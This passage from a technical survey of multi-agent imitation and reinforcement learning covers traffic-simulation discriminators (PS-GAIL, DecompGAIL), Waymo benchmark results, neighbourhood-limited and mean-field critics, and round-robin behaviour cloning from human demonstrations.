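For some games, a small imitation error is enough to guarantee low exploitability. Bergerault and colleagues prove this for experts with dominant strategies, meaning that each expert's policy is best for it whatever the others do. With $n$ agents and a discount factor $\gamma$,

$$\text{Nash gap}\le\frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$ is the largest imitation error of any agent. An agent's error is the absolute difference between its action probabilities and its expert's, summed over actions and averaged over the states the experts visit. For two agents, $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}} = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 4, while the largest possible gap is 20.

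When every agent has a dominant strategy, they have nothing to coordinate, since each can ignore the others. At the pillar, each robot's best side depends on what its partner does, so neither has a dominant strategy. Bergerault and colleagues therefore also prove a more general bound, which adds a term for how much an agent's best response can change when its partners make small errors.

This term is zero at the pillar as long as the errors are small. Suppose both experts always go left and each learner does so 95% of the time. Going left is still each robot's best response. The learners match in 90.5% of trials, and if one robot switched to always going left, they would match in 95%, so the Nash gap is only 0.045.

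In matching pennies, by contrast, one player wants the two choices to match, the other wants them to differ, and the experts choose each side half the time. If one learner goes left 51% of the time, the other's best response jumps from an even split to always choosing one side. This makes the term large, even though the player who exploits the error gains only 0.02 per round when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The general bound can therefore greatly overstate how much a player can gain from such errors.

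The smallest Nash gap consistent with a given imitation error is hard to compute. Bergerault and colleagues prove that finding it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium from scratch, even in a one-step, two-player game with fully known rewards.

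## Traffic simulation: how much of the scene each discriminator should see

The experts in traffic simulation are people, whereas in nearly all the experiments so far they were computer programs. Developers of self-driving cars need simulated road users that react realistically to the car they are testing, and recordings of real traffic supply the demonstrations. One of the largest collections, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, contains about 487,000 training scenes. Each lasts nine seconds and records the positions of up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians ten times a second, so every timestep is a joint expert sample.

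These people never trained as a team, but they share traffic rules and habits and can see one another. A green light or a car edging forward works like the visible coin in the coin game, so simulated drivers can coordinate by reacting to what they observe. Judging how well a simulated driver coordinates is harder, because its view also contains many things it did not cause.

### One discriminator for all the cars

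Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, introduced parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), a special case of MAGAIL in which all cars use the same policy and the same discriminator. The cars can still behave differently, because each acts on its own observation. This includes the car's speed and lane position, along with the distances and relative speeds that 20 simulated laser beams measure around it. The discriminator scores one car's observation and action at a time. (The paper calls it a critic, but it does a discriminator's job.)

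When 100 simulated cars share a policy, each timestep gives that policy 100 examples to learn from, whereas separate policies would get one each. However, sharing requires the designer to assume that all drivers have the same abilities and goals, and that a driver's reward does not depend on what the others do at the same moment. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers do not fit these assumptions exactly.

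Earlier driver models learned alone among replayed recordings, so they did poorly once copies of them controlled all the cars. The agents that Song and colleagues trained one at a time had a similar weakness. PS-GAIL trains the cars together and adds more of them during training. The demonstrations were 45 minutes of traffic from each of two American highways. In 20-second tests with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the recorded trajectories than single-agent GAIL did, with fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road.

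These failures persisted, and a follow-up from the same group, *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019), added hand-written rewards to reduce them.

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) still uses the per-car design but corrects one of its side effects. Under the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, a car receives a negative reward at every step where the discriminator classifies its driving as artificial. In the paper's simulator, a car's episode ends when it crashes or leaves the road, so the car can limit its total penalty by crashing early. The researchers therefore add a constant to every reward and adjust it during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. DM²'s imitation reward had the opposite problem of favouring long battles.

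### A good driver with bad neighbours

*DecompGAIL* identifies another cause of PS-GAIL's failures, which it calls "irrelevant interaction misguidance". Suppose a simulated car drives well while two cars near it collide. The car's view now includes a collision, which almost never happens in the recordings, so the discriminator gives the car a low score. Like the jolt in the beam, the low score doesn't show which agent was at fault.

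To locate the problem, the paper splits the discriminator's signal for car $i$ into four terms:

$$D_i=\phi_1(x_i,m)+\sum_{j}\phi_2(x_i,x_j)+\phi_3(x_{\text{nb}},m)+\phi_4(x_i,x_{\text{nb}},m)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the car's movements so far, $x_j$ for those of neighbour $j$, $x_{\text{nb}}$ for those of all its neighbours, and $m$ for the map. The terms measure different things:

- $\phi_1$: how the car follows the road.
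- $\phi_2$: how it behaves towards each neighbour.
- $\phi_3$: how the neighbours behave towards the road and each other.
- $\phi_4$: patterns that involve the car, several neighbours and the map at once.

The split is a way to think about the signal, not a sum that PS-GAIL's network actually computes.

The third term causes most of the difficulty. A car with $n$ neighbours forms $n$ pairs with them, but the neighbours form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among themselves, so the number of irrelevant interactions grows roughly with the square of $n$. The last column of the table assumes that each pair of neighbours has an independent 1% chance, at any given moment, of doing something that never appears in the recordings.

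| Neighbours | Pairs that include the car | Pairs among the neighbours | Chance that at least one pair of neighbours misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 85% |

In a scene with 128 road users, 127 pairs would include the car and 8,001 would not.

An ideal discriminator outputs zero for any view that never occurs in the recordings. Under GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, the car's reward is then zero however it drives. With 20 neighbours, the car would get useful feedback only 15% of the time. Its reward would also keep dropping to zero for reasons unrelated to its actions, which would add noise to its updates.

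### Separate scores for the road and each neighbour

DecompGAIL replaces the single score with several narrower ones. A scene score $S_i$ takes the car's own movements and the map. For each neighbour, an interaction score $I_{ij}$ takes the two road users' movements and their relative position. No score takes two neighbours at once, so none can register that they have collided with each other. The car's reward is

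$$r_i=-\log(1-S_i)-\sum_j w_{ij}\log(1-I_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=10\,e^{-d_{ij}/2.5}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two. If distances are in metres, a neighbour 5 metres away has a weight of 1.35, one at 10 metres 0.18, and one at 20 metres 0.003. The weights therefore narrow the input a second time. They may narrow it too much on fast roads, where a driver has to react to a car much further ahead.

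The separation is incomplete because an interaction score still depends on the neighbour's movements. If a neighbour swerves for no visible reason, that score may fall even though the car did nothing wrong.

Leaving out the neighbours' interactions also creates a gap. A driver who brakes without cause can make the car behind swerve into a third car, and the braking driver's own scores may not reflect that crash. DecompGAIL therefore adds a share of nearby road users' rewards to each car's own:

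$$r_i^{\text{social}}=r_i+\sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad \lambda_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/2.5}$$

When the swerving car crashes, its reward falls, and the reward of the driver who braked falls by part of that loss. The reward therefore includes some of the neighbours' interactions again, but they can no longer mask a car's own scores. DecompGAIL then trains the policy on the social reward with independent PPO. Its critic uses the same features as the policy, so it is not a centralized critic in the sense of MADDPG.

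Dropping the fourth term creates a problem that the social reward does not fix. Suppose three drivers each go left or right, and the recordings contain only the combinations in which an even number go left, all equally often. Any two of the drivers then show all four combinations of left and right equally often, as if they had tossed coins. Scores for single drivers and pairs therefore cannot detect the rule, but a score for all three could. Real traffic probably has few patterns that are visible only when three drivers are considered together, but merging into a gap between two cars does depend on both of them.

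### Stability and ablation tests

The paper first tested whether more neighbours made PS-GAIL less stable by giving its discriminator the nearest 5 neighbours, the nearest 10, or all those within 60 metres. With more neighbours, the discriminator's scores for the simulated cars fell and varied more, and the simulations became less realistic. DecompGAIL also received all the neighbours within 60 metres, but its scores stayed near the ideal value of 0.5 and its realism improved steadily.

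The next table gives results on 880 validation scenes. Realism is Waymo's overall score. Collision likelihood measures how probable the recorded outcome, usually no collision, is under the simulations. It is not the share of cars that avoid a collision. All versions started from the same kind of policy, trained by behavioural cloning.

| Training after cloning | Realism | Collision likelihood |
|---|---|---|
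| None | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| PS-GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.9494 |
| PS-GAIL with the best gradient penalty | 0.7776 | 0.9704 |
| DecompGAIL without the scene score | 0.7801 | 0.9794 |
| DecompGAIL without interaction scores | 0.7772 | 0.9573 |
| DecompGAIL with equal weights for all neighbours | 0.7819 | 0.9635 |
| DecompGAIL without neighbours' rewards | 0.7871 | 0.9788 |
| Full DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

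PS-GAIL made the cloned policy less realistic. A gradient penalty, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, recovered only part of the lost realism. The full DecompGAIL raised the collision likelihood score, where higher means more realistic, from 0.9667 to 0.9837.

The distance weights are essential, because with equal weights the separate scores did slightly worse than cloning alone, though they still beat PS-GAIL by 0.0145. The weights added another 0.0070, and the neighbours' rewards added 0.0018. The stability test separated the scores and gave distant neighbours less weight at the same time, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the steadier training.

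PS-GAIL's discriminator is local, but in traffic one agent's observation can cover dozens of others, which makes the input almost as wide as a joint discriminator's. A shortage of expert data probably caused the joint discriminators' failure in Rover Tower, but it is a less likely explanation here because there are hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. The discriminator can detect unrealistic behaviour well enough, but it gives the low score to the wrong car. Jeon and colleagues' argument for local inputs therefore holds only when the input covers a small part of the scene, which restricting it to one agent's observation does not guarantee.

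### The Waymo benchmark in 2025 and 2026

In Waymo's *Sim Agents* benchmark, a program receives one second of traffic and must generate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark then measures how likely the recorded future is under those simulations, in terms of speed, acceleration, distances, collisions and road rules. For example, if a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same range as the recorded speed, that speed gets a likelihood of 0.25. The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods. The benchmark also requires the self-driving car and everyone else to choose their next moves independently, given the positions so far. The two sides therefore cannot share a hidden source of randomness and have to coordinate through what they observe.

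DecompGAIL scored 0.7864 on the 2025 test set, the highest result in its paper's comparison. The next two methods, SMART-R1 and RLFTSim, scored 0.7858 and 0.7857. SMART-tiny, the cloned model that DecompGAIL builds on, scored 0.7814. DecompGAIL also had the highest interaction score, but its closest simulated paths were further from the recorded paths than those of most other methods.

These gaps are very small. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* calculates reference scores of 0.454 for random driving and 0.820 for an exact replay of the human drivers, both on a cleaned set of scenes. DecompGAIL's lead over SMART-R1 is less than 0.2% of the range between those two scores, and the published comparison doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

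*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the case for scoring each car separately. It uses no discriminator and gives all agents in a simulated future the same reward, based on how much the realism score of the whole set of futures changes when that one is left out. Even with this shared reward, it came within 0.0007 of DecompGAIL on the benchmark. DecompGAIL's separate scores clearly improve on PS-GAIL, but the benchmark results do not show that they are better than a well-designed shared reward.

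Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports a score of 0.7865 under the same protocol, 0.0001 above DecompGAIL. AutoWorld learns from recordings and laser scans without reward-based training. DecompGAIL still has the highest interaction score in the paper's comparison, at 0.8152 against AutoWorld's 0.8143.

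A higher realism score does not always mean safer driving. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the realism score fell from 0.7647 to 0.7189. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score collided more often than the policies it outscored.

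Errors in the data may explain part of this. Cornelisse found collisions in 4.2% of a sample of recorded trajectories and off-road driving in 16.3%, and considers nearly all the collisions labelling errors. These events make up half of the realism score, and a policy that copied the recordings exactly except for them scored only 0.72.

### Which scores need aligned timesteps

DecompGAIL's scene score takes one road user's movements and a fixed map, so shifting everyone else's recording by a few seconds would not affect it. The interaction scores, however, require aligned timesteps. Suppose one car crosses a junction in the first three seconds and another crosses in the next three. If the second car's recording is shifted three seconds earlier, the expert data show the cars driving through each other, and the discriminator learns to score this as normal driving.

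Local discriminators needed no such alignment in the coin game because each expert's record already contained that expert's observations. Traffic recordings contain positions, so researchers have to reconstruct each driver's view from everyone's position at the same moment. PS-GAIL's simulated laser beams and DecompGAIL's pairs both require this alignment. Once the views are reconstructed, the discriminator can train on them in any order.

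Even perfectly aligned recordings can omit the reason for a driver's action. They come from sensors on a single car, which cannot detect everything that other drivers see. Wang, Xiang and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle beyond the sensors' range. In the data, the car stops for no apparent reason, and a simulated driver may learn to stop on an empty road. The obstacle corresponds to the hidden coin, and no choice of discriminator input can recover it from the recorded positions.

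Raw laser scans can restore some of the missing context, such as the shape of a blind corner. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this on nuPlan, another driving dataset, in scenes where the recording car's view of many road users was blocked. A model that learned only from recorded movements had a collision rate of 58.0%. Adding laser scans reduced it to 42.7%, and AutoWorld, which also predicts how the scanned scene will change, reduced it to 14.6%.

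## Critics limited to nearby agents in large teams

DecompGAIL gives distant road users little weight in a driver's reward. Engineers can similarly shrink a critic's input by leaving out distant agents. This reduces the computation needed for training, and it works if agents mainly affect their neighbours. It is riskier if a distant agent's action can immediately change the outcome.

### MADDPG-K: a critic for the nearest neighbours

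Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, changed MADDPG so that each agent's critic receives information only from that agent and its $K$ nearest neighbours. The actors stay the same. Their method, MADDPG-K, adds these steps to training:

1. At every timestep, the program measures the distance between each pair of agents and lists every agent's $K$ nearest neighbours, both before and after they move.
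2. It stores these lists in the replay buffer with the joint record.
3. To update an agent's critic, it looks up the listed neighbours' observations and actions and arranges them from nearest to farthest.
4. To compute the target value, it uses the neighbours at the next timestep, who may be different agents.

Suppose each agent contributes 20 numbers and each critic has two hidden layers of 128 units, as in the earlier calculation for MA-DAAC. With $K=2$, a critic has 60 inputs however large the team is. A hundred such critics have about 2.4 million weights in total, compared with 27 million for MADDPG. MADDPG-K also computes 4,950 distances per timestep for 100 agents. That number grows with the square of the team size, but each distance takes only a few additions and multiplications. In an informal timing test with identical networks, MADDPG-K was faster in large teams, and its lead widened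 beyond 45 agents.

Jensen and Goppelsroeder compared the two methods on three of the small simulated tasks, with ten runs per result. In the cooperative landmark task, they kept $K=2$ and increased the team from three agents to nine. With three agents the results were nearly identical, as expected, since two neighbours are then the rest of the team. In larger teams MADDPG-K learned faster and reached higher rewards. Its lead was largest with five agents and then shrank. They suspect that MADDPG would eventually overtake it as teams grew, because MADDPG-K's critic would cover a smaller share of the agents.

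In a task where agents had to hide their target from an adversary, the methods did about equally well. In a pursuit task, MADDPG-K learned more smoothly than MADDPG but did not reach a higher reward. Sorting the neighbours by distance may have helped there, because the critic did not have to infer which agent was closest. The tie with three agents suggests that sorting alone does not explain the gains in the landmark task.

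In these tests, a small $K$ removes less information than one might expect, because every agent in the standard versions of the landmark and adversary tasks observes the positions of all the others. The critic still receives everyone's position and lacks only some of the actions and velocities. Its input also grows somewhat with the team, because each observation gets longer. With nine agents, MADDPG's critic receives the same positions nine times from different viewpoints, so part of MADDPG-K's advantage may come from removing this repetition. Trimming redundant inputs also helped MAPPO's critic on some StarCraft maps.

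### How quickly influence fades with distance

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) gives a theoretical argument for ignoring distant agents. In its model, agents are connected by a fixed network, such as road links whose queues feed into one another. An agent's next state depends on its own action, its current state and the current states of the agents directly linked to it. Its policy and its reward, which lies between 0 and $r$, depend only on its own state and action.

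Take two starting situations that are identical for every agent within $k$ links of agent $i$ but different further away. Influence travels one link per timestep, so the difference cannot reach agent $i$ before step $k+1$. Until then, its expected rewards are the same in both situations. From step $k+1$ onwards, they can differ by at most $r$ per step, before discounting. Agent $i$'s values in the two situations therefore satisfy

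$$|Q_i-Q_i'|\;\le\;\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t r\;=\;\frac{r\,\gamma^{k+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $k=10$, $r=1$ and a discount factor of 0.7, agents more than ten links away can change the value by at most $0.7^{11}/0.3$, or about 0.07. The largest possible value is $1/0.3$, about 3.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is $0.9^{11}/0.1$, about 3.1 out of a possible 10. As a share of the largest possible value, the bound is always $\gamma^{k+1}$:

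| Discount factor | Bound with $k=2$ | Bound with $k=10$ | Links needed for a bound below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34% | 2% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 31% | 37 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 57% | 76 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 389 |

MADDPG-K's experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, so this bound would not have justified such small neighbourhoods even if the agents had been on a fixed network.

The bound is a worst case, because it assumes that a distant change arrives at full strength. In many systems the effects of the starting situation also fade over time. Qu and colleagues show that if they fade by a factor of $\mu$ per step, influence shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\mu$ per link. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\mu=0.8$, that factor is 0.72, and the bound for ten links falls from 3.1 to about 0.2 if the constant in the fading condition is 1. Without discounting, distance alone does not guarantee that influence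 shrinks. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves a similar decay there, but only if the agents' effects on each other are weak enough. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) shows that influence still falls by a factor of $\gamma$ per link when policies also use the neighbours' states.

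### Training with truncated critics

Qu and colleagues use this result to justify a truncated critic, which receives the states and actions of only the agents within $k$ links of a given agent. It outputs the full value averaged over possible states and actions of the remaining agents. The values being averaged differ from one another by at most the bound, so the truncated value is also within the bound of the true value. The critic is local when $k=0$ and centralized when $k$ is large enough to include every agent.

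An agent's action can affect its neighbours' rewards as well as its own, so each agent updates its policy with the sum of the truncated critics of all agents within $k$ links. The method provably comes close to a policy that small changes cannot improve, with an error that shrinks as $\gamma^{k+1}$. Such a policy can still be poor. In the Climb Game, the agents earn 7 if both choose the second action, and neither can gain by changing alone, but they would earn 11 if both chose the first.

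The amount of computation needed for training depends on how many agents are within $k$ links of each agent. With $k=2$, this number, including the agent itself, is at most five on a line and 13 on a square grid where each agent has four neighbours. If every agent is linked to every other, even $k=1$ includes the whole team, so truncation doesn't reduce the computation.

Qu and colleagues tested the method on a line of eight agents with a discount factor of 0.7. Only the leftmost agent earned a reward, which it received whenever it was on. It was on if its neighbour had been on one step earlier. Agents 2 to 7 could choose to switch on, which always worked if the neighbour on their right was on and worked 80% of the time otherwise. The last agent could switch on at will. The team's reward rose with $k$, but only slightly beyond $k=1$.

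The algorithm's update rule explains this. With $k=0$, agents 2 to 8 learn nothing, because their own rewards are always zero. With $k=1$, agent 2 also learns from agent 1's reward, and once it always chooses to switch on, it succeeds at least 80% of the time. Each additional link lets one more agent learn, but that agent can only raise its left neighbour's chance of success from 80% to 100%, so influence falls at least fivefold per link, on top of the discounting. Truncation therefore loses much less in this game than in the worst case, where agents beyond one link could account for 49% of the value.

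In a second test, 36 users in a six-by-six grid sent data packets through shared access points. Two users who sent to the same point at once blocked each other. Critics with $k=1$ or $k=2$ did better than local ones, but $k=2$ was only slightly better than $k=1$. In this task, a user's action affects its neighbours immediately, but it can only block users one link away.

### When a distant agent matters at once

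The distance bound assumes that influence takes time to travel. Suppose two agents stand eleven links apart, each with a switch, and agent 1 earns 1 whenever both press at the same moment. With a discount factor of 0.7, the bound for $k=10$ would let the distant agent change agent 1's value by at most 0.07, but the distant agent's first action can change it by 1. The proof does not apply because agent 1's reward depends directly on the action of an agent outside its neighbourhood.

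A truncated critic can still be useful here. If the distant partner presses half the time, the immediate reward for pressing averages 0.5, and an exact truncated critic learns this. The average policy update is then the same as with a centralized critic, by the argument Lyu and colleagues used for local critics. But truncation brings back the non-stationarity that centralized critics were meant to reduce.

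Leaving out distant agents' rewards does more damage. In Qu and colleagues' method, the partner's update would include only the rewards of agents within ten links, so the partner would never learn that pressing its own switch helps agent 1.

Physical distance can also be the wrong way to choose which agents a critic includes. In Rover Tower, the tower that guides a rover may be farther away than other agents. A critic limited to the nearest agents could then leave out the one whose message matters most. Iqbal and Sha's attention critic, by contrast, learned to focus on that agent. Jensen and Goppelsroeder suggest replacing physical distance with a learned measure of how closely agents are related, but they did not test this.

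### Mean-field critics: replacing the neighbours with an average

Another way to keep the input small is to summarise the neighbours' actions. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this with an approximation that *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes in two steps:

$$Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)\;\approx\;Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$$

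Here $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours. The first step treats the value as an average over pairs of agent $i$ and one neighbour. The second step replaces the neighbours' actions with their mean, $\bar a_i$, which for discrete actions is the share of neighbours choosing each one. If three of four neighbours go left and one goes right, the critic receives 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. This part of the input has the same length however many neighbours there are, although the state $s$ may still grow with the team.

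If all neighbours are interchangeable, their average action can preserve everything that matters about what they did. In a crowd, for example, it may be enough to know how many people are moving each way. Averaging loses information when it matters which neighbour took each action.

Suppose robot A carries a beam with robot B while robot C works nearby on something else. Going left is worth 1 to A if B goes left and C goes right, but 0 if B goes right and C goes left. The average of B's and C's actions is the same in both cases, so a mean-field critic has to give them the same value unless the state reveals the difference. That value is 0.5 if the cases are equally common. A critic that received only the nearest neighbour's action could tell the cases apart if B were the nearest.

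*Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reduces this loss by sorting agents into types and giving the critic a separate average for each type. This would help A if its beam partner had its own type. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) instead selects neighbours by importance, and argues that this is especially necessary in large teams whose agents have limited views.

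*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the average also leaves out the neighbours' states. The average is circular too, because each agent's best action depends on it and it depends on what the other agents choose. Agents therefore act on the average from the previous timestep, which requires them to know what their neighbours just did and doesn't help with a simultaneous first choice like the one at the pillar.

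### A thousand agents without a centralized critic

Some large systems need no critic that covers several agents. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) trained controllers for buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each controller is trained to keep its building's energy costs low and meet the building's demand over time. Together, the buildings must keep their average use of grid electricity below a limit $c$.

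The method requires separable dynamics, where one building's actions never change another building's state. Rewards and electricity use must also be sums of the buildings' separate contributions. In terms of Qu and colleagues' network, the buildings would have no links, and only the shared limit connects them.

The controllers handle that limit with a number $\lambda$ that works like a surcharge on grid electricity. Each policy takes $\lambda$ as an additional input and trains alone with many different surcharges, so it learns how much electricity to use at each one. During operation, every building keeps its own copy, $\lambda_i$, and repeatedly makes two adjustments:

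$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\alpha(u_i-c/N)\big),\qquad \lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i-\epsilon(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the building's current grid use, $\bar\lambda_i$ is the average surcharge of the buildings it communicates with, and $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are step sizes. A building that uses more than an equal share raises its surcharge. The second adjustment brings neighbouring surcharges closer in value, so information about total demand spreads through the network.

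This exchange of surcharges was necessary in a test with seven buildings, two of which had twice the demand of the others. Without it, the two large users raised their surcharges to the maximum of 15 because an equal share was too little for them. The group stayed below the grid limit, but only by postponing demand indefinitely. When the same trained policies exchanged surcharges, they met both the limit and the demand. Their cost was on average 0.086% higher than with a central coordinator that always knew the total use.

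Amaya-Corredor and colleagues then ran the system with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. The running time grew in proportion to the number of agents, and the surcharges still converged to a common value. They trained only two policies, one for normal and one for double demand, in 27 minutes total, and copied them as often as needed instead of training 1,000 agents together. They compared costs with the central coordinator only for the seven buildings, so they did not establish how small the difference would be with 1,000 agents.

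The study therefore shows how far training can scale when agents barely interact. It excludes tasks such as several robots handling one object, navigation in a shared space and pursuit. The method cannot handle the example of the two robots with the beam, because each robot's movement immediately changes the force on the other.

### The price of decentralization in maintenance

Separable dynamics are not enough to justify limiting a critic to nearby agents if the reward depends on the agents jointly. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) studied a system with four components that wear out independently. Each component has its own agent, which can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The agents share the costs, including a large penalty that depends on the probability that the whole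 system fails.

The researchers varied how many components the system needed in order to work. They chose a small system so that a planning program with access to all the information could find a nearly optimal policy, with cost $C^*$. The price of decentralization is the extra cost of separately acting agents, relative to that policy:

$$\frac{C_{\text{dec}}-C^*}{C^*}$$

The methods lost an average of 0.3% when all four components had to work and 10.3% when any one was enough. Each agent should simply maintain its own component if all four are needed, but if one is enough, repairing a component may waste money when another agent is already maintaining a cheaper one.

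A one-step example with two broken components shows the difficulty. Suppose repairs cost 50 and 30, system failure costs 240, and one working component is enough. The best plan is to repair only the cheaper component, which costs 30. Bhustali and colleagues prove that, in a game like this, a method that represents the team's value as a sum of separate values for each agent chooses to repair both components, which here would cost 80. Repairing looks good for each agent on average because it prevents a failure whenever the other agent does nothing.

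The study also allows a comparison of centralized and local critics. IACC and IAC are both actor-critic methods that reuse old experience, but IACC has a centralized critic and IAC has local ones. The table shows the difference in cost between them for the best of ten training runs, calculated from the published costs.

| Components needed | IACC, centralized | IAC, local | MAPPO, centralized | Independent PPO, local |
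|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| 1 of 4 | 6.3% | 14.9% | 7.4% | 8.6% |

The centralized critics did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. The benefit was clearest when the system needed only one working component, where IACC's cost was less than half of IAC's. Bhustali and colleagues did not test critics that received information about only some of the other agents. It would be hard to justify leaving out agents based on distance, because the condition of all four components affects the risk of failure at the same time.

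The problem remained even when every agent had all the information during operation, as in DCMAC, where each agent still chose its own action. DCMAC's loss was 6.8% when one component was enough, compared with 0.8% for a single learned controller that chose all four actions together. With full information, separate agents could in principle follow the best joint plan exactly, so most of DCMAC's loss probably comes from how the agents learn. DCMAC's best policy maintained only one component, while the nearly optimal plan maintained two.

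The best IACC agents found a simple way to coordinate without communicating. Two of them repaired their components every five steps, on staggered schedules, and the other two let theirs fail. Without a clock, the two active agents timed their repairs using estimates of their components' condition, which worsened in the same way after every repair.

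## IBMARL: a person demonstrates one robot at a time and centralized critics choose

Programs supplied the demonstrations in most of the experiments so far. A program can control a whole team at once, which a person can't do well. In *R2BC*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) tried to steer three simulated robots together with three analog sticks on two game controllers. They often ended up concentrating on one or two robots, or laid the controllers on a flat surface and worked the sticks with both hands.

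The obvious solution is to have one operator per robot. *CoHuB* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) recorded 600 joint demonstrations of simulated humanoid robots this way, with each operator wearing a virtual reality headset. Each headset needed its own copy of the simulation, so a shared session had to keep the copies consistent. *DUET* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used two operators for two real robots and aligned the recordings using synchronized clocks. The paper describes data collection as the main bottleneck in training such pairs. Neither project used more than three robots.

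A single operator can also demonstrate a task by switching between robot arms. In *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026), the timesteps for three arms line up even though one person controls only two at a time while the third holds still.

### Round-robin behaviour cloning

Mattson and colleagues' method, round-robin behaviour cloning (R2BC), keeps the whole team moving while the person steers one robot:

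1. The person controls agent 1 for an episode, while every other agent runs its current policy.
2. The program adds agent 1's observations and the person's actions to agent 1's dataset.
3. Control passes to agent 2, and so on through the team.
4. At regular intervals, each agent's policy trains on its own dataset by behavioural cloning.

For agent $i$, with dataset $\mathcal D_i$, cloning reduces the squared error

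$$L_i=\sum_{(o_i,a_i)\in\mathcal D_i}\lVert\pi_i(o_i)-a_i\rVert^2$$

The formula uses one agent's record at a time, so different agents' timesteps don't need to line up. The person provides the coordination by watching the teammates and adapting to them. If robot B's current policy usually passes the pillar on the left, the person steers A to the left too. By the time the person takes over B, A has learned to go left, and the person can follow the same convention.

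This works only if the person is consistent. The squared error is smallest at the average action, so if half of A's demonstrations steer left and half steer right from the same position, the cloned policy drives straight at the pillar.

Mattson and colleagues compared R2BC with joint behavioural cloning on four simulated tasks with two or three agents. The demonstrator was a trained program, so it could provide good joint demonstrations. R2BC still matched or beat joint cloning on every task. The proposed explanation is that a well-coordinated team rarely makes mistakes, so its recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. With R2BC, half-trained teammates do make mistakes, and the demonstrator shows how to respond. R2BC also did about as well as DAgger with a joint expert.

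Part of the advantage comes simply from the joint cloning method's use of one network to control the whole team. When the researchers trained a separate network for each agent on the same joint demonstrations, the results improved significantly on two of the four tasks and stayed about the same on the others.

With human demonstrations and three real robots, R2BC's average score over five starting layouts was 3.25 times that of joint cloning in navigation and 5.9 times in pushing a block. The navigation difference was statistically significant only when a supervisor could free stuck robots (p = 0.077 without this help). The joint demonstrations came from the person with two controllers, so the test compares what one person can record using each method and doesn't measure how well robots can learn from good joint expert samples.

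### Do the teammates need to move?

In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) trained small robots to push 28 boxes into a central bin, each using only its own camera. To record demonstrations, one operator drove one robot among nine others, which either stood still or moved under a policy trained earlier. In tests with ten robots, the policy trained mainly among motionless robots moved more boxes per minute than the one trained among moving robots. The researchers suspect that moving robots made the examples of avoiding others less consistent. Several rounds of retraining and recording, similar to R2BC, did not change the overall finding.

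A single robot could do this job alone, so the others matter mainly as obstacles. Motionless teammates are less useful when the agents are physically connected. Mattson and colleagues recorded demonstrations among motionless or randomly acting teammates and got unreliable results, notably in a task where two agents move one ball between them.

Policies improved substantially when Matsumoto and colleagues restricted the operator to the robot's own camera stream. This fits the condition from the coin game that an expert should act only on what the learner can observe.

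### Demonstrations with no teammates at all

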